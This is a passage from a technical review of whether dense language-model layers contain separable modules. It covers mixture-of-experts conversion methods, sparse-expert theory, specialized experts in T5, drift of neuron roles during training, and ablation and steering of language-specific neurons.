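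Next, the method divides each layer into 64 experts of equal size and sets how many to merge into the shared expert. If a share $r$ of the layer's neurons is specialized, the shared expert gets a share $0.7 - 0.5r$ of the neurons, starting with those that have the highest average activation. Balanced k-means then groups the remaining neurons by their activation profiles. For each routed expert, the router averages the gate vectors of its neurons and takes the dot product of that average with the token's vector, and the experts with the highest scores run.

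Suppose 40% of a layer's neurons are specialized and the user wants to run 75% of the layer, or 48 of its 64 experts. The shared expert takes up 32 of the 48, and the router picks the other 16 from the remaining 32. In a layer with no specialized neurons, the shared expert takes up 45, and the router picks 3 from the remaining 19. The converted model depends heavily on neurons that run on every token.

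The main evidence that the specialized neurons form groups is a heat map of the similarity between tasks in Qwen2.5-7B. Tasks of the same kind activated similar specialized neurons and formed visible blocks. But such blocks would also appear without separate groups, if every neuron responded to its own mixture of tasks, as long as related tasks had similar effects on each neuron. *ExpertWeaver* also lacks the comparison with an untrained model that Pochinkov and colleagues made.

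### The cost of moving from neurons to groups

Before building any experts, *ExpertWeaver* tested how sparse the layers are. For each token, it kept the half of the neurons with the largest gate values and set the rest to zero. The table compares this method with the conversion into experts by average accuracy on five tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Neurons run per token | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
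|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 72.8 | 75.2 |
| Single neurons, chosen by gate value | 50% | 68.2 | 72.9 |
| ExpertWeaver's experts | 75% | 60.4 | 67.0 |

Switching off half the neurons, selected individually, lowered performance by 4.6 and 2.3 points, while switching off only a quarter of them in groups lowered it by 12.4 and 8.2. Part of the difference arises because the router estimates which groups to keep from an average gate vector, whereas the single-neuron test computes every gate before selecting neurons. The rest arises because switching off a group removes some useful neurons along with useless ones. The comparison does not separate the two causes, but it shows that these layers are much closer to being sparse in single neurons than in the groups this method finds.

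LLM-Pruner permanently deletes parts of a model, so the same parts are missing for every input. At the same 25% reduction, it scored 65.0 on Qwen2.5-7B, two points below ExpertWeaver, and 48.2 on Llama-3-8B, more than twelve points below. On math word problems with Qwen2.5-7B, LLM-Pruner and another deletion method failed almost completely, while ExpertWeaver kept some of the model's ability. Choosing neurons for each token therefore helps, but how much depends heavily on the model and the test.

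### Random and clustered experts after further training

*LLaMA-MoE* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared random and clustered experts on a gated model, Llama-2-7B. It divided the model's feed-forward layers into experts in four ways and trained each version further on ordinary text. One version assigned neurons to experts at random, and another grouped them by clustering their up vectors. The other two scored each neuron by how much removing it would change the model's loss, and let experts share important neurons.

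The random division had the best average score. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the other divisions introduced a bias that made recovery harder, because the router and experts were learning at the same time. They stopped training the clustered version after 15 billion tokens because it was far behind, although they say a fair conclusion requires at least 15 to 20 billion. Their clustering also ignored the gate vectors, which strongly influence when a neuron fires. The result is therefore evidence against grouping by up vectors, but it does not show how groups based on activations would have performed under the same training.

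After 200 billion tokens, the deeper layers of the randomly divided model had come to use different experts for different subject areas, with similar experts for GitHub text and scientific papers. Since the experts began as random sets of neurons, these preferences must have come mostly from the further training. Specialized experts in a converted model are therefore not evidence that the original dense model contained them, just as specialized experts in EMO, which was trained from scratch to be modular, are not evidence about dense models.

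With little or no further training, random groups do much worse. Pei and colleagues gave several conversion methods the same light fine-tuning on 2,048 text samples, with 75% of each layer running. LLaMA-MoE's random experts scored 25.8 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation from four options, which is no better than guessing. CMoE scored 69.4, but it also has a shared expert and a router built from its neurons' weights, while LLaMA-MoE's router starts from random weights. A method that clusters read vectors scored 60.8, so some of CMoE's lead over random groups does not depend on clustering by activation.

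*DOT-MoE* (Bamba, Chavan and colleagues, 2026) learns the grouping instead of computing it from activations. Each neuron has an adjustable score for every expert. At each training step, the method assigns each neuron to one expert, favoring high scores and giving every expert the same number of neurons. It then adjusts the scores and the router to improve the model's text predictions and bring them closer to the original model's. The neurons' weights stay fixed, so any recovered performance must come from the grouping and the router.

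With 25% of its neurons active, Llama-2-7B averaged 61.5 on six tests, compared with 44.5 for CMoE and 76.6 for the undivided model. Bamba and colleagues also compared how well different methods reproduce a single layer's output. The table shows these results beside the earlier ones.

| Comparison | Random groups | Other groups | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-MoE: average score during further training | Highest | Lower | Nothing for the clustered version |
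| CMoE: HellaSwag accuracy after light fine-tuning | 25.8 | 69.4 | Router and shared expert |
| DOT-MoE: error in layer 31 of Llama-2-7B | 10.62 | 0.61 (CMoE), 0.29 (learned) | Router; shared expert in CMoE |
| DOT-MoE: average accuracy with groups of attention heads | 46.2 | 64.1 (learned) | Nothing |

The last row gives the cleanest positive result. Bamba and colleagues divided the 28 attention heads in each layer of Qwen2.5-7B into 14 pairs and ran 7 pairs per token. Both versions had a trained router and the same training procedure, so the 17.9-point difference comes from the pairing. How attention heads are grouped can therefore matter a great deal, but a group of 128 of the 18,944 neurons in one of the model's feed-forward layers may behave quite differently from a pair of heads.

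*Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks* (2025) found a similar advantage for clustering in an image classifier. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 75.4% with clustered experts and 58.6% with random ones.

A dense model can also be converted to a mixture of experts without working out which neurons belong together. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) expanded a 2-billion-parameter dense model into a 5-billion-parameter mixture of experts. It kept the whole trained layer as a shared expert and filled 20 routed experts with overlapping random halves of the same neurons. The shared expert preserved the original computation from the start, so the routed experts did not have to follow any existing division.

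### Whether the same groups appear each time

If a layer contained a fixed set of modules, different calibration texts should reveal roughly the same groups. But the groups can be based on very little data. CMoE runs Llama-2-7B on eight Wikipedia passages, 16,384 tokens in all, and marks only the ten largest activations per token. Each neuron gets 15 marks on average, and most get fewer because the most active neurons account for a large share. Two neurons could easily be clustered together because of a few words that happen to occur in those passages.

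*ExpertWeaver* compared calibration sets on Qwen2.5-7B and found that the choice of text changed the converted model's average accuracy by up to about three points. The model averaged 67.0 with all of the paper's Flan-v2 tasks and 65.8 with general web text. With a quarter, half and three quarters of the tasks, it averaged 63.9, 66.1 and 65.6, respectively.

These scores do not show whether the groups changed, because very different groups can perform similarly, as T5's random and co-activation groups did under ideal selection. A direct test would be to cluster the same layer's neurons twice, using a different set of texts each time, and count how many pairs of neurons are grouped together both times. If the two divisions were unrelated and each had 64 equal groups, only about 1.6% of the pairs grouped together in the first would also be together in the second, so even partial stability would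 be easy to detect.

Learned groups can keep changing throughout training. *Spectral-MoE* (Broveak, Kubicka and Tambe, 2026) extends DOT-MoE so that the number of running experts varies by layer and by token. During the conversion of Llama-2-7B, an average of 8.92% of the routed neurons changed expert at each of the last 500 training steps. The figure dropped to 0.33% at the final step, which Broveak and colleagues attribute to the learning rate falling to zero. The groups stopped changing because training ended, not because the method had settled on one division. But the same neurons may have moved back and forth between experts that suited them equally well, so much of the division could still have been stable.

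The converted model still performed well for its kind, averaging 62.8 on six tests with about a quarter of its neurons active. Even the number of groups seems to matter little. After fine-tuning, Bamba and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 67.7 with 8 large experts and 67.2 with 148 small ones. Many ways of dividing a layer seem to work about equally well, which is hard to reconcile with a single set of sharply bounded modules.

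### When sparse experts can replace a dense layer

A dense layer might behave like a mixture of experts (MoE) even if its own neurons do not fall into groups. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, asks whether some MoE, with no restriction on its weights, could reproduce the layer's outputs while running far fewer neurons, and finds that the answer depends on the inputs.

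Suppose the inputs are vectors of $d$ numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) that is the same in every direction, scaled so that their average squared length is 1. Consider an MoE with $m$ experts of $s$ neurons each, which runs $k$ experts per input and weights them equally. Boix-Adsera proves that there are positive constants $c$ and $c'$, the same for every $d$, such that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - f_{\text{MoE}}(x) \rVert^2 > c' \quad \text{whenever} \quad ks < d/2 \ \text{ and } \ m^k \le e^{cd}.$$

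Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over inputs. The MoE therefore cannot copy its input accurately with fewer than $d/2$ active neurons, although copying is one of the simplest tasks for a dense layer. The second condition limits the number of possible combinations of experts.

The proof divides the inputs into regions, one for each combination of active experts. Within a region, the MoE is a dense network with fewer than $d/2$ neurons, so its output depends on fewer than $d/2$ directions of the input. It can copy the input only if the region is so thin that inputs hardly vary in the other directions. But a Gaussian spreads inputs evenly in all directions, so each thin region contains only a tiny fraction of them, and there are too few combinations for thin regions to cover enough of the inputs.

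The result changes when each input combines only a few directions from a larger list, which Boix-Adsera calls a dictionary. The superposition hypothesis uses the same assumption. Suppose every input has length at most 1 and combines at most $k$ of $m$ directions, which are nearly at right angles to each other. Then an MoE with $m$ single-neuron experts, only $k$ of which run on each input, can approximate any linear function $f(x) = Ax$, where $A$ is a matrix.

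The construction is simple. Let $v_i$ be a dictionary direction of length 1. Expert $i$ reads how much of $v_i$ the input contains and writes $Av_i$, scaled by that amount. The router runs the experts for the $k$ directions that make up the input, and together they output

$$\sum_{i \in S(x)} (v_i \cdot x)\, A v_i \;\approx\; Ax,$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of those directions. (Each expert also multiplies its output by $k$ to cancel the router's weight of $1/k$.) If the directions are exactly at right angles, the sum equals $Ax$. Otherwise the error is at most $\gamma \lVert A \rVert$, where $\gamma$ measures how far they are from right angles and $\lVert A \rVert$ is the most that $A$ can stretch a vector.

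In the most extreme case, each input has 1,000 numbers, one of which is a 1 and the rest zeros. An MoE can copy such inputs by running only one neuron for each one, while a dense layer has to run at least 1,000.

Boix-Adsera extends the result to polynomials in which the dictionary directions interact in limited ways. The theorem also assumes that the router can identify the right directions. For this, he relies on earlier work with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find such dictionaries. Real activations are only approximately sparse and real feed-forward layers are not polynomials, so he treats the theorems as a reason to expect hidden MoE structure and tests for it experimentally.

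### Training new experts to imitate a layer

The experiments use distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another. Boix-Adsera took the middle feed-forward layer from each of three small language models: Pythia-70M, Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M. He ran Wikipedia text through each model and recorded about 4 million vectors entering the layer. He then trained small dense layers and MoEs as students to reproduce the layer's outputs for these vectors. The MoEs had 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts plus a shared expert, which contained half of the neurons that ran on each input.

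The MoE students reproduced the layers considerably better than dense students with the same number of active neurons. In Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M, some MoE students matched dense students with eight times as many active neurons.

As a control, Boix-Adsera replaced the recorded vectors with Gaussian ones that had the same mean and covariance, and again used the original layer's outputs as the correct answers. The MoE students had no significant advantage on these inputs, so their advantage on real activations can't come simply from having more total weights. It must come from some structure that the Gaussian vectors lack. That structure could be a sparse dictionary, as in the theorem, but the control also removes every other pattern beyond the mean and covariance, such as a tendency of the vectors to cluster around common words.

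The best students had some neurons that ran on every input. In Pythia-70M, a student with 256 active neurons left 2.97% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained when all of them belonged to routed experts, and 2.28% when half belonged to a shared expert. Boix-Adsera thinks the shared expert makes training easier, since a student without one could in principle compute the same function. He tested one layer per model and measured how closely the students matched its output. He did not test how well a whole model would predict text with a student in place.

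A student's experts are new neurons with newly trained weights. Pythia-410M's layer has 4,096 neurons, so a student with 100,000 experts has about 24 times as many, and the training does not link any of them to a neuron in the original. The experiments are therefore evidence about the function the layer computes on real text, but they do not show that the layer's own neurons fall into groups.

A layer's function can be split into separate experts even if its neurons don't specialize, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose the only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the layer has to copy them. Both neurons are linear. One reads and writes along (0.71, 0.71) and the other along (0.71, −0.71). Their activations are 0.71 and 0.71 on the first input, and 0.71 and −0.71 on the second. In both cases their combined output equals the input, up to rounding. A student model could do the same job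 with two experts, one for each input, and run only one at a time. But both of the original neurons are equally active on both inputs, and ablating either one damages both outputs equally, so a damage matrix would show no separation between the neurons.

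## Specialized experts in T5 and when they form during pre-training

MoEfication puts neurons that fire together into groups called experts, but these experts may not have different functions. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023), Zhang and colleagues looked for functions in the experts of a pretrained T5. They did not fine-tune the model or add a router, so the grouping only labeled each neuron with its expert.

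### Scoring neurons on 576 sub-functions

They chose three broad functions and split them into 576 sub-functions, each a yes-or-no question about a text:

- **Semantics** (529 sub-functions): which of two senses a word has in a sentence.
- **Knowledge** (39): whether a fact is true. Each sub-function covers one kind of relation and mixes real facts with false ones, made by swapping in a wrong subject or object.
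- **Tasks** (8): questions from seven standard datasets, such as whether a film review is positive.

To score a neuron, they ranked the texts by its highest activation on any token in each text, then computed the ranking's average precision. This is the share of "yes" texts among those ranked so far, taken at each "yes" text and then averaged. If six texts are ranked yes, yes, no, yes, no, no, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. A neuron could also score high by firing on the "no" texts. Scores run from 0.5 for a useless neuron to 1 for a perfect one.

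The best neurons scored much higher in the trained model than in one with random weights. The best scores for tasks rose from layer to layer, while those for semantics and knowledge hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues then listed the top 1% of neurons in each layer for every sub-function. In the trained model, lists for the same function overlapped more than lists for different functions, though knowledge and task lists also shared more neurons than expected by chance. In the untrained model, all overlaps were near the 1% expected by chance.

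### Whether high-scoring neurons gather in the same experts

Zhang and colleagues divided each layer into 16 experts and counted how often each expert's neurons appeared in the lists for a function. They called an expert functional if chance would produce so high a count less than once in 1,000 times. They also measured how concentrated the listed neurons were:

$$\text{concentration} = \frac{r/n}{Mk/N},$$

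where $r$ is the expert's count, $n$ its number of neurons, $M$ the number of sub-functions, $k$ the length of each list and $N$ the number of neurons in the layer. Suppose a layer has 3,200 neurons in 16 experts of 200. The eight task lists have 32 places each, or 256 in all, so an even spread would give every expert 16. An expert with 48 has a concentration of 3.

The table shows the share of experts that passed the test, followed by their concentration. It includes Switch Transformer, a Google model similar to T5 but built with mixture-of-experts layers.

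| Model and grouping | Semantics | Knowledge | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained T5, random groups | 1.6% / 0.26 | 0.1% / 0.03 | 0.1% / 0.02 |
| T5, random groups | 25.2% / 1.20 | 6.1% / 1.03 | 0.7% / 0.22 |
| T5, MoEfication groups | 33.8% / 2.00 | 21.4% / 2.69 | 12.0% / 3.28 |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6% / 1.04 | 5.2% / 0.65 | 0.3% / 0.07 |
| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35.4% / 1.49 | 26.0% / 1.56 | 21.9% / 1.60 |

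A quarter of T5's random groups count as specialized for semantics because the test treats the 529 semantic lists as independent, although many of them share neurons. In the layer of 3,200 neurons, an expert would have about 1,058 places in these lists by chance, and the test counts it as specialized if it has more than about 97 above that. A single neuron that appears in 110 lists can therefore make an otherwise average expert pass. There are only eight task lists, so one neuron can add at most eight places, which is too few to make an expert pass, and random groups rarely pass. MoEfication groups are best compared with random groups in the trained model. The difference is 8.6 percentage points for semantics, 15.3 for knowledge and 11.3 for tasks.

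Testing each sub-function separately avoids the problem. Random groups then pass 0.1% of the time, as expected, while T5's MoEfication groups pass 3.0% of the time for semantics, 3.8% for knowledge and 3.9% for tasks. With 16 experts per layer, these rates amount to roughly one specialized expert for every two combinations of layer and sub-function.

The concentration of 0.22 for random groups includes the zeros that Zhang and colleagues entered wherever no expert passed. A random group that does pass must have a concentration of about 2. The MoEfication groups are also fairly loosely specialized. At a concentration of 3.28, an expert holds about a fifth of the top neurons for the average task, and these make up only 3.3% of its own neurons.

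Some concentration follows from how MoEfication works. Two neurons with nearly identical activations get nearly identical scores on every sub-function, so grouping neurons that fire together also groups neurons with similar scores. This would happen in an untrained network too, but Zhang and colleagues tested the untrained T5 only with random groups.

Pochinkov and colleagues found some of the same overlaps between kinds of text in trained and untrained networks, and suggest that training refines a structure the network has from the start. A simpler explanation is that a network with random weights still responds differently to different words, so two kinds of text that share vocabulary will activate some of the same neurons.

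### Adding noise to the specialized experts

To test whether T5 needs its specialized experts, Zhang and colleagues divided each layer into 96 smaller experts and ranked them by their total score on four tasks. They added random noise to every activation in the top-ranked experts of the last four layers, where neurons predicted tasks best. Disturbing 10% of the experts in those layers, about 3% of all experts, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to chance level.

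For comparison, they disturbed the same number of individual neurons, chosen at random or by their scores. Disturbing experts did more damage than disturbing individual neurons only when the share disturbed exceeded 6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the neurons in an expert cooperate, so even high-scoring neurons cannot perform a function without the rest of their group. But they did not disturb randomly chosen experts, so the extra damage might come from disturbing any neurons that fire together, whatever their function.

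The noise itself may cause much of the harm. T5's neurons use ReLU and are at zero on most tokens. The noise had a standard deviation of 2, so it gave these inactive neurons sizable activations, half of them negative, which ReLU never produces. In Li and Janson's terms, this is largely spoofing, which feeds later layers false information, rather than deletion. Adding the same noise to other neurons controls for its general effect, but adding it to a group with unusually long write vectors would still do more harm.

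Accuracy also fell on five tasks that had played no part in choosing the experts. This supports the idea that the experts matter for tasks in general and counts against a close match between experts and single tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the damaged model could still tell word senses apart or recognize facts, so they filled in only one row of a damage matrix, with a task in every column. They also disturbed the neurons that scored highest on each of the four tasks separately, which could have filled in a four-by-four matrix, but they reported only averages over tasks. The experiment is evidence that the experts are necessary, but it does not test whether they are separable.

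In Switch Transformer, they restricted the router to either the experts specialized for a task or an equal number of other experts, then trained the model on 128 examples. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 74.5% with the specialized experts, 72.8% with the others, and 73.2% with no restriction. Avoiding the specialized experts therefore lowered average accuracy by less than half a point, and the model did better without them on two of the seven tasks. The training adjusted the write vectors and the router, so it may have adapted the remaining experts to the tasks.

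### Using the experts during fine-tuning

*Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, by Qiu, Huang and Fu, tests whether the groups are useful when a model learns a new task. They clustered neurons by read vector in only one or two of the later layers, usually into 64 experts per layer. During fine-tuning, each token used the 16 or 32 experts whose average read vectors matched it best. Most experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, in this case in the attention layers.

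Converting the models to use experts before fine-tuning raised average scores on eight language tasks from 84.35 to 85.09 in BERT-Large and from 84.61 to 85.45 in GPT2-XL. The gain remained when the experts were merged back into an ordinary dense layer after fine-tuning. Converting a model only after ordinary fine-tuning brought no gain on average. The experts therefore helped by changing what the model learned, because training on each token left out the neurons in the experts not selected for it.

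The same procedure with random groups scored 0.11 points below ordinary fine-tuning, so sparsity alone does not explain the improvement. The number of active neurons does not explain it either, because training with the unselected experts gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning even though they contained about 57% of the active neurons, compared with about 43% for the selected experts. Qiu and colleagues infer that some neurons interfere with learning a given task, and that clustering groups these neurons together well enough for them to be excluded.

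Expert use also differed between tasks. One expert ran often on two of the eight tasks and hardly at all on two others, while another ran often on all eight. The selection barely changed during fine-tuning, but little change was to be expected because LoRA left the read vectors fixed. These experiments show that grouping by read vector gives useful information about tasks, but, like the MoEfication experiments, they do not test whether the model can fail at one task and still perform another.

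### Experts settle before neurons

To see when specialized experts form, Zhang and colleagues trained a T5-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 5,000. The share of specialized experts and their concentration rose quickly and then stayed fairly level. For each sub-function, they ranked the experts by the average score of their neurons and correlated the rankings at successive checkpoints. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for experts and after about 75% for single neurons. Rankings of random groups also stabilized more slowly than those of experts. They conclude that training first builds a coarse modular structure and then refines what each neuron does.

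Averaging alone doesn't explain the difference. An average over many neurons is usually steadier than any one neuron's score, but averaging over random groups also shrinks the differences between groups, which determine their ranking. Suppose that the lasting differences between neurons have a variance of 1 and that each neuron's score also varies randomly at each checkpoint, with a variance of 1. The correlation between checkpoints is then 0.5. In random groups of 200 neurons, both variances shrink to 0.005, so the correlation is still 0.5.

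Now suppose that all the neurons in a group share a tenth of the lasting variance. The lasting differences between groups then have a variance of about 0.105, against 0.005 for the random variation, and the correlation rises to 0.95. The random groups in Zhang and colleagues' experiment therefore rule out a pure averaging effect. But a weak resemblance among an expert's neurons is enough to make experts look far steadier than single neurons, and that resemblance could be as general as a similar firing rate.

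The experiment took the experts from the final checkpoint, traced those groups of neurons back through training, and found that the groups ranked in much the same order early on. This does not show that clustering the neurons at 15% of training would have produced the same groups, because a model could keep changing which neurons fire together while the average scores of the final groups held steady.

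Neighboring checkpoints can also be highly correlated even when the first and last differ greatly. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* followed neurons in two models with built-in experts, OLMoE and OpenMoE, and ranked them by how much they contributed to the layer's output. The median correlation between neighboring checkpoints was 0.94 in OLMoE and 0.84 in OpenMoE, but between the first and last it was only 0.34 and 0.45. Experts were again steadier than neurons, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.92 between neighboring checkpoints. Neurons changed rank even between checkpoints where the router's choices hardly changed, mostly because of changes within experts.

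### A function that outlasts its neurons

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) tracked neurons for much longer in a dense model, OpenCoder-1.5B, and combined the tracking with ablation. The functions were 169 elements of Python, such as the `for` loop. For each element, Wilam selected the 5% of neurons that responded more to it than to the same word in a comment, string or name. At a single checkpoint, two sets of prompts with different surrounding code gave selections that overlapped by 84%, so 16% of any change could be measurement noise.

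The selections never settled. Near the end of the two-trillion-token run, about 46% of a typical selection was gone after another 20,000 to 30,000 steps, nearly three times the noise level. To check that the method could detect settling, Wilam inserted artificial examples of it into the data. The method detected over 99% of the abrupt cases but missed gradual ones that began after 500 billion tokens.

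The model's performance was much more stable. For 16 of the elements, Python's grammar determines what comes next at some position, such as the colon after `for x in y`. The model's error at these positions stopped falling within the first 4% of training. Yet ablating the neurons selected at each checkpoint did increasing harm. Relative to ablating a random set, it raised the loss by a median of 0.06 at the first checkpoint, 0.25 after 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end. Only 14% of the neurons selected after 84 billion tokens were still selected at the end of training. Ablating that earlier set in the finished model raised the loss by 0.14, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42, which made it hard to distinguish from a random set, even though the ability it had supported early in training was intact.

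Some structure did persist, as 57% of the neurons that left a selection later returned, compared with 17% of similar neurons that had been outside it at the same time. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons able to serve each element, from which the model uses a changing sample. This would reconcile the findings, since an expert's average score could stay level while individual neurons joined and left it. The T5-Base experiment also covered less training, at most about 52 billion input tokens compared with 84 billion in the opening phase alone of Wilam's record, so its neurons might have kept changing in a longer run.

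The apparent stability of neurons depends heavily on how researchers select them. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) tracked the neurons that contribute most to recalling facts and found that their importance stayed volatile in the dense OLMo-7B but settled within 100,000 steps in OLMoE. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) selected neurons that activate similarly across five separately trained models and found that most of them persisted between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, particularly in deeper layers.

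*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that the circuit Pythia models use to match verbs to singular or plural subjects was diffuse early in training and generally became sparser. In the finished one-billion-parameter model, one pathway ran from ten neurons that register the subject's number, through a single attention head, to eight neurons that control the verb. These few neurons were chosen for their effect on one grammatical decision, and their persistence is weak evidence about groups of hundreds of neurons.

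### Selectivity in larger models

Larger models have room to give more functions their own neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) measured how much they do this by looking for "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in other models. They ran about 10 million tokens through two separately trained models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a Rosetta pair if each was the other's most correlated match.

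In language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the total number of neurons and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share of the total falls by nearly 80%. Untrained models produced few matches and no trend.

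Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model of superposition in which features compete for clean representation in single neurons. Let the feature of rank $r$ have importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and let $s_r$ measure how cleanly one neuron isolates it. The network maximizes

$$\sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up an already clean feature brings little benefit. At the optimum, another unit of isolation is worth the same for every feature that receives any, which gives $1+s_r = (r_0/r)^\beta$ up to a cutoff rank $r_0$ and no isolation beyond it. Adding up the isolation shows that the budget grows as $r_0^\beta$, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, more slowly than the network. The most important features also become cleaner as the network grows, while a growing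 majority of neurons stays mixed.

The measurements fit this prediction. In larger Pythia models, the write vectors of Rosetta neurons pointed more sharply toward a few output words, while those of other neurons remained unselective. Rosetta neurons also fired increasingly on code and mathematics as model size grew, although all the Pythia models had the same training data. One Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B picked out JavaScript from code in several languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 0.98. A JavaScript-responsive neuron without a counterpart in other models scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of random selection.

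These results measure selectivity in single neurons. They do not show that the selective neurons form groups or that the model depends on them. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) suggests that this dependence can fall even as selectivity rises. Ablating neurons selective for the agent of a sentence, the one who performs the action, lowered performance at identifying agents by 2.9% and 1.9% in the two smallest models but raised it by 1.9% and 14.4% in two larger ones. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, and the largest of these models had only 57 million parameters outside its word embeddings, but the harm from ablation also weakened with size in GPT-2 and Pythia models.

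## Neurons specific to one language

Languages are a convenient place to look for separable functions because a multilingual model does much the same work in each one, and researchers can measure damage to each language using text in that language. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) proposed a score for finding neurons that fire mainly on one or two languages. They applied it to LLaMA-2, BLOOM and several other models, with up to seven languages: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. Many later experiments use the same score.

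### Scoring neurons by how unevenly they fire

The score, LAPE (language activation probability entropy), needs only firing rates. Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and counted how often each neuron's activation was above zero. In gated layers they looked only at the gate value. If $p_k$ is a neuron's firing rate in language $k$, then

$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k .$$

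A low score means the neuron fires mostly in few languages. For example, a neuron might fire on 30% of French tokens and on 1% of English and Chinese tokens. Its shares $q_k$ are then 0.938, 0.031 and 0.031, which contribute 0.061, 0.108 and 0.108 to the entropy, for a total of about 0.28 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Equal rates in all three languages would give the maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

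Only the ratios between the rates matter, so a neuron that fired a hundred times less often in every language would get the same score. To exclude neurons that rarely fire, Tang and colleagues also require a firing rate above the 95th percentile of all rates in at least one language. In LLaMA-2-70B this cutoff is 0.515, which would exclude the neuron in the example but not one with the same score and rates of 0.60, 0.02 and 0.02. The method keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and assigns each to every language in which its rate exceeds the cutoff.

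### Where the neurons lie

In LLaMA-2-70B, this yielded about 23,000 language-specific neurons. English had 836, and each of the other languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. These counts add up to about 34,500 because some neurons are assigned to more than one language, with an average of about 1.5 languages per neuron.

Neurons specific to one language lie mostly near the start and end of the network. The second layer has about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four layers have over 1,000 each. Translations of the same text have the most similar internal vectors in the middle layers. Tang and colleagues infer that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and the last layers convert it back into words.

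Not every model has this early cluster. In BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, almost all the language-specific neurons were in the last third of the network. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley et al., 2025) applied LAPE to four newer models and 21 languages and also found the neurons mainly in the later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were concentrated in layers 17 to 28 of 32.

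### What ablation did to each language

Tang and colleagues set each language's neurons to zero and measured perplexity on all seven languages. Perplexity rose mainly in the target language. Chinese and Japanese were the clearest exception. They share about a quarter of their neurons and some of their characters, and ablating either language's neurons raised perplexity in both. Ablating neurons chosen because they fired on more than 95% of a language's tokens, without comparing languages, produced no clear pattern.

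They also had LLaMA-2-70B answer open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how much lower the ratings were after each ablation than after random ablation.

| Neurons ablated | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | **1.72** | 0.66 | 0.39 | −0.11 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| French | 0.49 | **1.72** | 1.06 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
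| Spanish | 0.67 | 1.65 | **1.34** | 0.39 | 1.08 | 0.43 |
| Vietnamese | 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.86 | **0.79** | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Indonesian | 0.51 | 1.12 | 0.68 | 0.32 | **1.58** | 0.19 |
| Japanese | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1.05 | **1.15** |

For four of the six neuron sets, ablation harms the set's own language most. Ablating the Spanish set harms French more than Spanish, and ablating the Vietnamese set harms French, Spanish and Indonesian more than Vietnamese. Ratings start at different levels, from 2.99 for Japanese to 4.42 for Indonesian after random ablation, so small differences between languages mean little. Some pairs, such as Chinese and French, still show a double dissociation, but French and Spanish do not.

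When asked in simplified Chinese to describe the view from Everest, the model without its Chinese neurons gave a sensible answer in a mixture of traditional characters and English. It could still answer the question, but it had lost control over which language and script it used.

### Steering the output language

If these neurons control the choice of language, activating them should change it. LLaMA-2-70B often answered questions in the wrong language, so Tang and colleagues raised the desired language's neurons to their average activation on that language. This increased the share of answers in the right language from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. GPT-4's ratings of the content changed little. They also got a fluent Chinese answer to a Spanish question by switching off the Spanish neurons and activating the Chinese ones.

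Gurgurov and colleagues tested such switches among 21 languages with six simple questions, such as "How are you today?" They added each target-language neuron's average activation to its current value and set the source language's neurons to zero or slightly below. In Llama-3.1-8B, this produced the target language 42% of the time with the top 1% of neurons and 55% with the top 5%. Replacing the target-language neurons' activations, rather than adding to them, produced it 43% of the time with the top 5%. It was easier to make the model switch to widely used languages such as Chinese and German than to those with little training data. A classifier checked only the language of each answer, so fluent answers in the target language counted as successes even if they made no sense.

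Deactivating a language's neurons did not always stop the model from using that language. When Gurgurov and colleagues deactivated the English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and asked 70 English questions, a few answers came out in Spanish, French or Russian. When they also deactivated the French neurons, answers shifted mainly to Russian. The model still gave some answers in English even after they had deactivated the neurons for several more languages.

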